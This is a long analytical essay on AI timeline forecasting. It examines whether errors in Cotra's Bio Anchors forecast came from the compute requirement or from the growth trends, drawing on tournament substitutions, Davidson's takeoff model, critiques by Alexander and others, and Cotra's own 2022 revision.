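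OpenAI's figures only partly support him. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents in October did better on the longer tasks than agents in March had done on the shorter ones. So at that modest success rate, the length of task agents could complete more than doubled in seven months, which is compatible with METR's long-run rate and perhaps with its faster recent one.

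The slow growth that Naam reports is at 80% success, which matters because a company needs high reliability before it can do without its engineers. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A single horizon averages over these differences, but an automated coder would have to do all of these jobs.

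## How much does each input move the forecast date?

All the spread in Cotra's forecast dates comes from the training requirement, but the size of that spread also depends on how fast effective compute grows. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 reply to Alexander, describes estimating the compute needed for AGI as the hard part of the exercise. Even a quantity that is very hard to estimate would have little effect on the date if effective compute grew fast enough to cross the uncertain range in a few years.

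### Years per order of magnitude

Suppose effective compute grows at a steady rate of g OOMs a year, and the requirement lies D OOMs above today's level. Then:

**wait in years = D ÷ g**

If the requirement is really 2 OOMs higher than a forecaster thought, the gap is 2 OOMs wider and the wait is 2 ÷ g years longer. The same shift applies to every point in a distribution, which gives a general rule:

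**spread of dates in years = spread of the requirement in OOMs ÷ growth in OOMs per year**

In the worked example for Cotra's forecast, the gap is 7.3 OOMs in 2025, and growth of 2.46× a year closes it in 18.6 years. An error of 3 OOMs in the training requirement moves the forecast date by 7.7 years.

Measured growth has been much faster. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives 10.7× a year based on Epoch AI's data, combining 3.6× from more computation with 3.0× from better algorithms. With the same gap, the wait falls to 7.1 years and the 3-OOM error moves the date by 2.9 years. The last row of the table uses Epoch AI's newer figure of 5× for computation. The last column shows the effect of knowing only that Cotra's effective horizon length lies between one second and a billion seconds.

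| Growth per year | OOMs per year | Gap of 7.3 OOMs closes in | Cost of a 3-OOM error | Cost of 9 OOMs of doubt about the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.46× | 0.39 | 18.6 years | 7.7 years | 23 years |
| 10.7× | 1.03 | 7.1 years | 2.9 years | 8.7 years |
| 15× | 1.18 | 6.2 years | 2.6 years | 7.7 years |

The uncertainty about the horizon is the same in the first two rows, but in the second it spreads the forecast date over 14 fewer years. Better data on the trends can therefore narrow a forecast without reducing uncertainty about the requirement, provided the data show faster growth, while slower growth would widen the forecast.

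The trends can also move the date directly. Correcting the growth rate from 2.46× to 10.7× brings the date forward by 11.5 years. At the slower rate, a forecaster would have to lower the requirement by 4.5 OOMs to get the same change. In this example, the error in the growth rate, which researchers can measure, shifts the date more than a 3-OOM error in the requirement, which they can't measure.

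An error in the growth rate moves the date more when the requirement is further away. If the true rate is g′ instead of g, the date moves by D × (1/g − 1/g′) years, where D is the gap in OOMs. At a given growth rate, an error in the requirement moves the date by the same number of years whatever the gap. For example, Cotra's starting point for 2025 was too low. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the largest run that year leaves a gap of only 5.4 OOMs. Correcting the growth rate then moves the date by 8.5 years instead of 11.5, while a 3-OOM error in the requirement still moves it by 7.7 years at the slow rate and 2.9 at the fast one.

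Steady growth is a simplification, because growth in Cotra's model slows once spending hits its cap. If the requirement is 3e31 rather than 3e34, the date moves from 2044 to about 2036. If it is 3e37, the date moves to about 2056, or later once algorithms reach the limits she set for them. Underestimating the requirement by 3 OOMs therefore makes the date wrong by at least 1.5 times as many years as overestimating it by the same amount.

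### Tournament forecasts in Cotra's model

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts on subjects related to catastrophic risk. Three questions resembled Cotra's trend inputs. They asked about the cost of the largest AI experiment, the price of computing hardware, and the efficiency of training on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test.

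The institute and the researcher Rose Hadshar then put the answers into Cotra's model without changing her training requirement. Hadshar's 2023 analysis, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, reports the results.

| | Cotra (2020) | Superforecasters, median | Most aggressive | Most conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 4e17 | 7e17 | 1.5e18 | 3.6e17 |
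| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 7.5 |
| Cost of the largest run at the start | $1 billion | $35 million | $70 million | $10 million |
| Years for spending to double | 2 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| Years for efficiency to double | 2–3.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Probability TAI is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| Probability by 2100 | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |
| Median date | about 2050 | about 2090 | about 2065 | after 2100 |

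(The starting year is 2025 for Cotra and 2024 for the tournament. Hadshar lists Cotra's spending figure as 2.5 years, but the report's own calculation gives about two.)

The "most aggressive" column combines the group's low-end forecast for hardware prices with its high-end forecasts for spending and efficiency, and the "most conservative" column does the opposite. Hadshar treats the two columns as roughly a 90% interval around the median.

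With the same training requirement, replacing Cotra's trends with the superforecasters' moves the median date by 40 years. Hadshar finds that the doubling time of spending made the biggest difference, followed by the halving time of hardware prices. This is because spending growth adds 0.5 doublings a year to effective compute in Cotra's forecast and 0.12 in the superforecasters', while falling hardware prices add 0.4 and 0.24. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress, at 0.63 doublings a year compared with about 0.4 for Cotra, but this offsets less than half of the shortfall from spending and hardware prices.

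Faster algorithms helped even less than this suggests, because Cotra limits the total gain from them. If the test kept a limit of 3 OOMs, the middle of her range, algorithms would reach it in about 16 years at the superforecasters' rate. After that, only cheaper chips and bigger budgets would raise effective compute, and each OOM would take about nine years. A requirement of 3e34 would then become affordable in about 2081, compared with 2044 on Cotra's inputs. That is reasonably close to the published median of 2090, since the median requirement is somewhat above 3e34. The limit would also explain why the results barely changed when Hadshar slowed the tournament's efficiency trend to allow for slower progress on TAI than on image recognition.

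The test shows how far the trend inputs can move the date, but the tournament's inputs were poor. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. Doubling every 8.4 years from $35 million gives about $300 million in 2050, which is about what a 100-day run on 100,000 H100 chips already costs.

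Hadshar quotes the teams' written reasons, which explain their errors. One team thought costs had stayed around $10 million for several years. Others expected tighter budgets in the technology industry, or thought developers would run out of text to train on. Five of the eight forecasters in one team had used faulty data to forecast hardware prices, and the team concluded that its forecast was faulty too. Several had relied on an old Wikipedia article and predicted prices for 2024 that were worse than those already available.

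These were mistakes about facts that anyone could check, and new data revealed them within a year. Cotra had expected similar mistakes in her own hardware forecasts, which she called "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all her numbers. She thought most of her other estimates were more uncertain, but semiconductor specialists could have improved her price forecast, while nobody could do the same for the evolution anchor.

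Hadshar also warns that the trend inputs would matter much less if the training requirement were lower. For example, effective compute passes the lifetime anchor's median of 1e28 FLOP in about 2027 on Cotra's inputs and in about 2032 on the superforecasters' inputs. These dates are five years apart, compared with nearly 40 years for a requirement of 3e34 FLOP, because effective compute has to grow much less to reach 1e28.

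The superforecasters' doubts about TAI did not come mainly from their views on hardware and spending. With their inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35% chance that TAI is affordable by 2070, but in a survey after the tournament their median probability of TAI by 2070 was 3.75%. They would probably have rejected much of the rest of the model, such as its training requirement or its assumption that affordable compute leads to TAI.

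In *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, Hadshar ran the same kind of test on Epoch AI's direct approach, which derives its training requirement from scaling laws. The default settings give a median of 2036, the superforecasters' inputs give 2065 and the experts' give 2052. This time the forecasts of algorithmic progress account for a large part of the delay. The superforecasters expected efficiency to grow by 0.09 to 0.2 OOMs a year, while Epoch AI assumes 0.21 to 0.65. Cotra's range works out at about 0.09 to 0.15, so the superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra but less optimistic than Epoch AI. The same forecast can therefore make one model's date earlier and another's later, depending on each model's default assumptions.

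### Changing the trends and the requirement separately

The tournament tests never changed the training requirement. In 2025 the analyst John Crox changed both the trends and the requirement, one at a time and then together, in Davidson's takeoff model, which adds automated research to a brain-based requirement. The forecast dates are for AI that could automate the whole economy.

| | Davidson's requirement (1e36 FLOP) | Crox's requirement (2e32 FLOP) |
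|---|---|---|
| Davidson's trends | 2040 | 2032 |
| Epoch AI's trends | Late 2034 | Late 2028 |

In Davidson's original settings, effective compute grew about 2.5× a year. In Epoch AI's data it grew about 12× a year, combining 4× to 5× growth in computation with 3× growth in algorithmic efficiency. The model calculates efficiency from research effort, with each doubling of effort producing 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so Crox could not enter the 3× directly. He kept that ratio and raised the growth of effort to 2.4× a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3.

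To get a lower requirement, Crox started from current models and worked upwards:

1. He put the effective compute of the best models of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at about 1e27 FLOP, measured against 2022 algorithms. The developers had not published their figures, so he worked from a Meta model of known size and used the prices companies charged as a clue to the size of the others.
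2. He judged that these models could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, weighted by economic value.
3. He took Davidson's estimate of the effective compute needed to go further, which is 2 OOMs from 1% to 20% of tasks and another 4 from 20% to all of them. A model at 2.5% then has about 5.3 OOMs to go.
4. Adding 5.3 OOMs to 1e27 gives 2e32 FLOP, which is 3.7 OOMs below Davidson's figure.

The 2.5% is a judgement that Crox said was hard to ground in evidence, and he thought anything from 1% to 10% was plausible. Tests by METR suggested that the models could match people working for about four hours on research engineering problems, but these tests don't measure what share of a researcher's job AI can do. AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI disagreed about how soon AI would automate much of their work. As a rough check, Crox reasoned that automating 1% of the work of someone who earns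 $500,000 a year should be worth around $500 a month to an employer, which seemed to him about right and perhaps low.

Even so, an error in this share moves the date fairly little. If the share was 10%, models had about 4.5 OOMs to go, and if it was 1%, they had 6. This tenfold difference in the share changes the remaining requirement by 1.5 OOMs, or about a year and a half at 12× annual growth. Much smaller shares would matter more, and Crox notes that 0.25% would shift the results substantially.

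The size of the remaining gap is a bigger weakness. Davidson estimated it from seven considerations, including how animals' behaviour changes with brain size, so Crox's requirement still depends partly on biology. Crox used gaps of 4.5 OOMs in his aggressive scenario and 8 in his conservative one. The extra 3.5 OOMs would take more than three years at 12× growth a year, and longer in the conservative scenario, where growth slows sharply. The aggressive scenario reaches full automation by the end of 2026, and the conservative one in the mid-2030s.

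In Crox's runs, lowering the requirement moves the forecast date more than updating the trends does. It makes the date eight years earlier with Davidson's trends and about six years earlier with Epoch AI's. Replacing Davidson's trends with Epoch AI's makes the date five or six years earlier with the old requirement and three or four years earlier with the lower one. As the rule predicts, each change has less effect once the other is made, so together they move the date about two years less than the sum of their separate effects.

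The rule fits the sizes less well. At 2.5× a year, 3.7 OOMs should take 9.3 years, but the model gives eight. At 12× they should take 3.4 years, but the model gives about six, probably because growth in Davidson's model does not stay at 12×. The model allows at most 10% of the world's AI-relevant computing to go to a single training run, and training computation grows much more slowly once developers reach that share. Faster early growth gets them there sooner, so a requirement of 1e36 probably lies well beyond the fast period.

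The argument that fast growth makes the training requirement unimportant holds only while the fast growth lasts.

### Fixed values for uncertain trends

Both substitution tests replace Cotra's fixed values for the trends with other fixed values. Marius Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, objects to using single values at all. Uncertainty about how fast prices will fall should widen the distribution of dates, but in Cotra's model it has no effect. He concludes that "the uncertainty from the model is probably too low". Matthew Barnett, who later helped to develop the direct approach, makes the same point in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. Cotra's conservative and aggressive versions reflect some of that uncertainty, but her best guess does not.

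A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Cotra's best guess gives about a 10% chance that TAI is affordable by 2032. If effective compute had instead grown 10.7× a year from her 2025 starting point, it would have reached about 2.6e34 FLOP by then, and nearly half of her requirement distribution lies below that. A forecaster who had given the faster growth even a 20% chance would have calculated:

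**0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%**

The chance of TAI being affordable by 2032 nearly doubles with no change to the training requirement, and these early years mattered most to Open Philanthropy. Alexander suggests in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that a formal analysis with distributions for the trends might have identified algorithmic efficiency as a crucial input. But Cotra's alternatives still gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

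Barnett and Hobbhahn agreed about the flaw but expected correcting it to move the date in opposite directions. Barnett wrote that hardware prices had halved only about every 3.5 years over the previous decade. He gave an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic, so his corrected distribution was both wider and later. A commenter on *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* replied that a wider distribution also puts more probability on early dates, which should raise the probability of TAI by 2030. The commenter is right if the added uncertainty allows for both faster and slower growth, since Barnett's later date comes from his separate view that hardware progress would slow.

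Hobbhahn's corrected version had a median of 2036, and his aggressive version 2032. He changed both the trends and the requirement:

- He shortened the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency from 2–3.5 years to 1.3–1.6, because language models seemed to be improving faster than the image models Cotra had used.
- He lengthened the halving time of hardware prices from 2.5 years to 2.8.
- He assumed that a transformative model needs about a third of the brain's computation per second, where Cotra had assumed ten times the brain's. His reasoning was that people learn inefficiently compared with machines that can train on far more data in parallel.
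- He cut the weight on the evolution anchor from 10% to 3% and on the genome anchor from 10% to 1%, and moved most of that weight to lower anchors.

By the rule's rough estimate, most of the shift in his date came from the lower requirement, although his best-known criticism concerns the trends. His trends raise growth in the worked example from 2.46× to about 2.9× a year, which alone moves the 2044 date to about 2041. His change to the model's computation per second lowers the requirement by about 2.7 OOMs in Cotra's formula, because a smaller model also needs fewer examples. That alone moves the date to about 2037. Together, the two changes give 2035, close to his published median.

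Later data led Hobbhahn to withdraw his slower hardware trend. That trend relied on performance with 32-bit numbers, but developers train models with shorter number formats on specialised parts of the chip. When he and Epoch AI accounted for this, they found that hardware was improving faster than he had assumed. By December 2023 his median was 2030 or earlier, partly because of AI progress and partly because of arguments from Kokotajlo. His assumption about the brain has not been tested in a comparable way.

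### When the requirement dominates

The two kinds of error can be compared directly. At the slower growth rate g, an error of E OOMs in the requirement moves the date more than a correction from g to g′ does when:

**E > D × (1 − g/g′)**

For a correction from 2.46× to 10.7×, the term in brackets is 0.62. At the worked example's distance of 7.3 OOMs, an error in the requirement has to exceed 4.5 OOMs to move the date more than the growth correction does. At the evolution anchor's distance of nearly 14 OOMs, it has to exceed 8.6. If TAI is only 2 OOMs away, an error of 1.3 OOMs is enough. The growth trend matters more when the requirement is far off and forecasters disagree widely about growth, as Cotra and the superforecasters did. Disagreement about the requirement matters more when forecasters roughly agree about growth or think the requirement is close.

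The full width of Cotra's distribution still moves the forecast date more than any plausible dispute about growth. The medians of her lowest and highest anchors are 13 OOMs apart. Growth in compute would take 33 years to cover that gap at 2.46× a year and almost 13 at 10.7×, and longer if spending reaches a cap. The training requirement is therefore the largest source of doubt for someone who takes all six anchors seriously, but the trends probably matter more for someone who has settled on one anchor and is unsure of it by an OOM or two.

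In the tournament test, spending was the most important trend because the superforecasters expected budgets to grow very slowly. Efficiency is now the most important, because estimates of it differ far more than estimates of spending or hardware prices. With computation growing 3.6× a year, the 7.3-OOM gap closes in 8.5 years if efficiency grows 2× a year, the low end of its interval, and in 3.2 years if it grows 50×, the high end. At 10.7× growth, the requirement would have to be wrong by about 5 OOMs to move the date as much. Although efficiency is a trend input, for now its uncertainty is closer to that of the requirement than to that of chip prices.

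These comparisons all depend on how long fast growth lasts. Crox expected that developers could keep up their recent pace only until about 2030, when the next generation of data centres would cost each leading company hundreds of billions of dollars. He also listed limits on energy, chip production and data that would start to constrain growth at around the same time or after a few more orders of magnitude.

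Suppose effective compute grows 10.7× a year until 2030 and then falls back to 2.46×. From the worked example's starting point it reaches about 2.2e32 FLOP in 2030, and the three requirements used earlier give these dates:

| Requirement | Growth stays at 10.7× | Growth falls to 2.46× in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 3e31 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 3e34 | 2032 | 2035 |
| 3e37 | 2035 | 2043 |

The range widens from six years to 14. If growth later came only from cheaper hardware and a growing economy, as it does at the end of Cotra's forecast, an error of three orders of magnitude in the training requirement would move the date by more than 20 years. The requirement matters least to a forecaster who thinks developers will reach it during the present build-up of computing. If they don't, each further order of magnitude takes longer, so an error in the requirement moves the date further.

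## Did the 2020 forecast go wrong on the trends or on the requirement?

Cotra's median date is still more than 25 years away, so events have not yet refuted it, and only the forecast's inputs can be checked so far. When a commenter on Astral Codex Ten made a similar point about the forecasts that followed hers, Alexander agreed that calling them wrong was a judgement call. He called them wrong because later measurements contradict one of the inputs, and the measured value gives an earlier date.

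### Alexander's diagnosis

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander argues that Cotra got almost everything right except algorithmic efficiency. He finds her figures for spending and hardware prices close to what happened, but she assumed efficiency would grow about 30% a year, and Epoch AI measured about 200%. He thinks her anchors for the training requirement added little error, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out and left an average near the medium-horizon anchor, the one he finds most plausible.

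Cotra had acknowledged this weakness, writing that of the four main parts of her model, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." An early critic, the blogger nostalgebraist, quoted that admission and noted that the efficiency forecast came from one paper on image classifiers. His main complaint, though, was that the whole model depended on Moore's law continuing. Alexander thinks nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right that one or two roughly guessed inputs could decide the result.

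### How Cotra set the efficiency rate

In a 2020 study, Hernandez and Brown took six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019, trained each until it matched AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012, and counted the FLOP this took. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the computation required for a fixed result had halved about every 16 months. They also cited a longer record from outside machine learning. On fixed hardware, the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems halved every 13 months between 1996 and 2017.

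Cotra knew of only one other attempt to measure algorithmic progress systematically, Grace's 2013 study of six fields of computing. She didn't examine it closely, because it mostly predated deep learning, but a colleague who knew it thought the results were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

She then assumed slower rates, for two reasons. Large groups of researchers had worked directly on the tasks in both studies, which they can't do for a model nobody has built. Halving the compute needed to train TAI might also take progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control, whereas halving it for an image classifier takes progress on only one. She settled on halving times of 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, and said she expected many readers to want different numbers.

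Cotra's decision to slow the published rate of efficiency gains explains roughly 30% of the error in her rate. A halving time of 2.5 years, the middle of her range, is 0.4 doublings of efficiency a year. Hernandez and Brown's image-classification result gives 0.75, and Epoch AI's threefold annual gain is about 1.6. The other 70% of the error is the difference between those last two rates. Alexander makes a similar point in reply to a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, saying that Cotra's forecast would still have come out far too late even if she had rounded the published rate up.

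Some evidence of faster progress existed in 2020. A commenter on Cotra's later post *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) pointed out that Hernandez and Brown had also found shorter doubling times for some transformers and some game-playing systems. Cotra used the image-classification figure, which had the longest record. That was a defensible way to estimate a trend, but the transformers turned out to be much closer to the systems whose cost she was trying to forecast.

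### Checking the spending and hardware figures

Cotra forecast a $1 billion training run in 2025 at 4e17 FLOP per dollar, or 4e26 FLOP in total. The largest known run that year, Grok 4's, used about 5e26. The forecast was very good, given that the largest language model had used 3e23 when Cotra was writing. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten had thought that Cotra, as an outsider to finance, was ignoring the need for debt markets to fund investment on this scale, but wrote in 2026 that Cotra had been right.

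Cotra overestimated both the training budget and the price of compute by a factor of about two. These errors cancelled, so the forecast of training compute was more accurate than either of its parts. An H100 chip delivers something like 1e18 FLOP per dollar, so a run of 5e26 FLOP would cost about $500 million.

She expected the rapid rise in spending to end in 2025, and her assumptions after that have computation growing about 1.9× a year, compared with the measured 3.6× in Alexander's table. She may still be right that growth slows, but we can't yet tell from the public record because no developer has published a larger run since Grok 4.

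Alexander also overstates how much total growth Cotra and Davidson expected, and so understates how far their forecasts fell short. He writes that they expected AI to get 3.6 times better each year and that it actually got 10.7 times better. But in his own table, 3.6 is Epoch AI's figure for the growth of physical computation alone. Cotra's assumptions imply about 2.5× a year for computation and efficiency together, and Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) gives the same figure for Davidson's original model.

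### Checking the 2030 date

Crox got AGI in 2030 from Davidson's model by using both Epoch AI's numbers and a much lower training requirement. With the new trends alone he got late 2034, and he credits the trends with about half of the change. Alexander cites the 2030 date, which he attributes to Epoch AI's numbers, as evidence that the trends explain the error.

The same test supports Alexander more when applied to Cotra's own forecast. The table keeps her central requirement of 3e34 FLOP, her 2025 starting figures and her cap on spending, and changes only the trends. For this anchor, Cotra assumed that algorithms could improve at most a thousandfold after 2020, so some rows include that limit and others don't.

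| Trends used | Year the requirement becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| Cotra's trends | 2044 |
| Computation grows 3.6× a year after 2025, until spending reaches the cap | 2044 |
| Efficiency grows 3× a year, up to a thousandfold | 2044 |
| Efficiency grows 1.7× a year (Hernandez and Brown's rate), no limit | 2039 |
| Efficiency grows 3× a year, no limit | 2032 |
| Efficiency grows 3× with no limit, and computation grows 3.6× | 2030 |

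Faster growth in computation does not change the forecast date by itself. Spending reaches its cap in about 2031 instead of 2042, but by 2044 the budget is the same either way. Faster gains in algorithmic efficiency also barely change the date if the total gain is still limited to a thousandfold. At 3× a year, algorithms reach that limit during 2026, and after that the date depends on chips and spending.

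Alexander writes that correcting efficiency alone would have brought the forecast very close to current views. For the central anchor, that is true only if the correction removes the limit on total efficiency gains as well as raising the rate. He doesn't mention the limit, though it is at least as important as the rate he criticises. It was also harder to check in 2020, because past progress doesn't show where progress will stop. There is now some evidence about it. If gains on existing tests carry over to TAI, algorithms had improved more than 700-fold by 2026 at Epoch AI's rate, and more than 1,000-fold by 2024 at the 6× a year that Ho and colleagues estimated.

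The last row gives Alexander's date without changing the requirement, so his conclusion fits Cotra's central anchor better than it fits the model he cites. That row also assumes spending of about $200 billion on a single training run in 2030.

### Did the anchors cancel out?

Alexander says that removing every anchor except the medium-horizon one barely changes the forecast. In the worked example, that anchor's median alone gives 2044, while all the anchors together give 2052, a difference many readers would notice. Even if the extreme anchors cancelled out exactly, that would show only that the average doesn't depend much on them, not that it is close to the true requirement. Alexander suggests that it was close, since an average of many anchors is meant to land near the real value and "Bio Anchors did", though he allows that this may have been luck.

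Nobody knows the real training requirement, because nobody has shown that TAI has arrived. The corrected trends don't help to find it. With measured growth in efficiency and computation, and Cotra's cap on spending, a requirement of 3e34 puts TAI in 2030 and a requirement of 3e37 puts it in 2035. Observations up to 2026 fit both.

His evidence on the horizon anchors would be relevant to the requirement if it were sound. He uses METR's results to rule out the anchor based on seconds, and he calls the one based on years unlikely because most human projects can be split into shorter ones. He adds that forecasters at the AI Futures Project expected the important threshold to lie between a few weeks and a few months. If they were right, he says, all three horizon anchors were off by at least an order of magnitude.

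All of this treats METR's time horizon as if it were Cotra's effective horizon length. Cotra's *Two year update* puts the effective horizon of a pure language model at about one subjective second. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, a system built on such a model, had a METR horizon of about 12 hours. Its developer had also trained it on longer problems, so its true effective horizon is unknown, but a long METR horizon clearly doesn't require training examples of the same length. METR's measurements therefore don't show which of Cotra's horizon anchors is closest.

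### The argument against giving credit

A critic who replied to Alexander on the forum LessWrong thinks he is too generous. The critic objects to Fermi estimation, the habit of combining rough guesses. It works when each guess is roughly right, because errors in different directions partly cancel. If five numbers are each off by about a factor of two, their product is typically off by a factor of between four and five. But if the estimator has no way of knowing one of the numbers, the product can be off by any amount.

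The effective horizon length in Cotra's formula is exactly such a factor, so accurate values for everything else can't rescue the product.

The critic also objects to averaging the anchors. Averaging helps when several methods measure the same thing with independent errors, as when two studies estimate the effect of malaria nets, or when a forecaster isn't sure which of several sensible scenarios will happen. In both cases the individual estimates have to be reasonable. The critic doubts that Cotra's were, since more than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematode worms, which had little to do with how humans evolved. The critic argues that if a method produces one estimate like that, people should trust its other estimates less, even if an equally odd estimate at the other end cancels it.

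This is a good argument against Alexander's use of cancellation. It is weaker against Karnofsky's defense of the evolution anchor as an upper limit, because an upper limit can include computation by irrelevant worms and still be valid.

The critic then claims, without enough evidence, that Cotra got the computation needed for AGI seriously wrong. The last row of the table shows that the trends alone can account for the difference between her date and current forecasts, so an earlier date doesn't prove that her requirement was too high. Alexander's praise for the anchors and the critic's condemnation both depend on a measurement of that requirement, which no one has made.

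### Test-time compute

The critic's other main objection concerns test-time compute, the computation a model uses while it works on an answer. The critic credits test-time compute with much of the recent speed-up in AI progress and calls it the kind of shift Yudkowsky had said would upset any forecast based on scaling.

Alexander had considered this. He accepts that there was a kink in the trend around 2024 but thinks it was too small to explain a twenty-year error, and says it affected something Cotra wasn't measuring. A commenter on the critic's post estimated that test-time compute had given developers about two years of progress nearly free, but expected little more from it because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also lists among its evidence that "inference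 scaling wasn't as big as believed".

The timing supports Alexander. Epoch AI's threefold rate covers years before developers made much use of long reasoning, so test-time compute can't explain why Cotra's rate was wrong.

The shift is a more serious problem for the rule that turns the inputs into a date. Cotra asks when a developer can first afford to train a transformative model, and assumes that running it costs little by comparison. If a model can do transformative work only by reasoning for a long time on each task, a developer may be able to afford the training some years before anyone can afford to run enough copies. The correct date would then be later than the rule gives, whereas the critic takes the shift as a reason for earlier dates.

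### The year attached to the requirement

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on an objection from a commenter, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra estimated that the technology of 2020 was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. She based this partly on comparisons between other machines and their biological counterparts. A dialysis machine is less efficient than a kidney, for example, and a solar panel is more efficient than a leaf. Schneider-Joseph observes that most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, so someone using the same method in 2000 or 2040 would get nearly the same answer.

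The forecast's efficiency trend reduces the training requirement from 2020 onwards. If the estimate of that requirement would have been the same twenty years earlier or later, starting the reduction in 2020 is arbitrary. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this.

With Cotra's slow efficiency trend, the mistake would be fairly small. Algorithms that double in efficiency every 2.5 years improve about 250-fold in twenty years, or 2.4 orders of magnitude. At 3× a year, they improve about 3.5 billion-fold, or 9.5 orders of magnitude. The starting year therefore matters far more under Alexander's correction than it did in the original forecast. Accepting the faster trend makes it hard to be confident in a requirement that would have looked the same in any year.

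The objection is weaker against the rest of the neural network anchors. Cotra took the relationship between model size and training data from networks that existed in 2020, so that part of the estimate is specific to that year. Even so, the trend and the requirement aren't fully separate, because what the requirement means depends on how fast algorithms are improving.

### Would another parameter have moved instead?

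A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that Cotra may have started from her conclusion. If social pressure favoured a respectable date around 2050, and she had used a faster efficiency trend, she might have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable again. The commenter was accusing her of the motivated reasoning that most people do most of the time, not of dishonesty.

Alexander replied that looking into the details had made him believe this less. He said Cotra had little freedom in choosing the efficiency rate because she had only one usable study, and that nearly everything else in the model was about right. The commenter answered that Cotra's 2022 revision shortened her timeline through several changes, none of which simply raised the efficiency rate, so other reasonable versions of the model had already been available.

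The commenter is right about the freedom to choose parameters, since Cotra set several of the anchors' medians and all of their weights by judgement. Kokotajlo recalls that when the report came out, he went through its spreadsheet, changed the values he disagreed with and got a median of about 2030. He says that working with the model changed his intuitions and that he didn't choose parameters to fit a date he already had in mind, though he agrees that people often do.

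The limit on algorithmic progress keeps the date at 2044 whether efficiency grows 1.3× or 3× a year. Without that limit, keeping the date near 2044 with 3× growth would have meant raising the requirement to about 1e43 FLOP, an implausible figure a hundred times the median of the evolution anchor. There is no evidence that Cotra chose the limit to keep the date fixed. But because of it, the date depended much less on her efficiency rate than Alexander's account implies, and a better rate might not have changed her mind in 2020.

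### Cotra's own revisions

Cotra updated her forecast in August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, moving her median from 2050 to 2040 and raising her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The *Two year update* lists her reasons roughly in order of importance.

- **A lower bar for TAI.** In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost any job a remote worker can do, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research. If AI developers needed ten years to build an AI scientist and automated researchers made them ten times faster, they would need one.
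- **Less need for long training examples.** She had expected a transformative model to learn new skills as quickly as a person, which might take very long examples to train. An AI that only has to speed up AI research could do without this, because it can learn from huge amounts of existing code.
- **An anchor for scaled-up language models.** Her old short-horizon anchor assumed an average of about 32 seconds of experience per example. She now gave significant weight to about one second, which is what a language model needs.
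- **Feedback from investment.** If AI products make money, companies will spend more on research, so hardware and algorithms should improve faster than past trends suggest.
- **Evidence from the intervening years.** Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters expected.
- **Cheaper hardware.** Her 2020 figure for FLOP per dollar was nearly ten times too low.

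The first three reduce the training requirement, either directly or by changing what the system has to do. So in 2022 the person who knew the model best thought her largest mistakes were in the requirement. She described her trend forecasts as simple extrapolations she hadn't thought about much, but didn't list the efficiency rate as an error. One commenter asked whether she still used a doubling time of 2.5 years when others had begun to estimate one year.

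According to Cotra, most of the changes came from thinking and talking to people, and few came from events. The commenter who suspected social pressure thought it significant that her revision went in the same direction as opinion around her. Cotra had raised this concern herself, writing that most of her friends already believed in short timelines. She also wrote that she had an incentive to revise too slowly, because a big change would make her earlier views look unreasonable.

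One measurement did raise the requirement. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that training data should grow in direct proportion to a model's parameters, which means an α of 1 in Cotra's formula instead of 0.8 and a requirement about 800 times higher. Commenters found it strange that a more efficient way to train should make TAI look further away. This happens only because Cotra fixed the size of the model from the brain. Someone who fixed a level of performance instead would conclude that TAI needed less compute. Experiments could settle α, unlike most of the requirement, but they left open whether the new value should make the forecast earlier or later.

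Her hardware correction may have overshot. She multiplied the 2020 figure by 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, a combined factor of about 9.4. If prices then fell as she expected, a dollar would have bought nearly 4e18 FLOP in 2025, about four times what the H100 estimate gives. The original projection of 4e17 was closer, at about 2.4 times below the H100 estimate, although the figures may not count costs in the same way.

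The new language-model anchor is the part of her revised requirement that forecasters can now test. With one second per example, the formula gives about 1e30 FLOP. If efficiency has grown 3× a year since 2020, the largest run of 2025 is equivalent to 1.2e29 FLOP at 2020 efficiency, and at measured growth rates a run will reach 1e30 during 2026. If no transformative system appears in the next few years, forecasters will have to move much of that anchor's weight to higher requirements.

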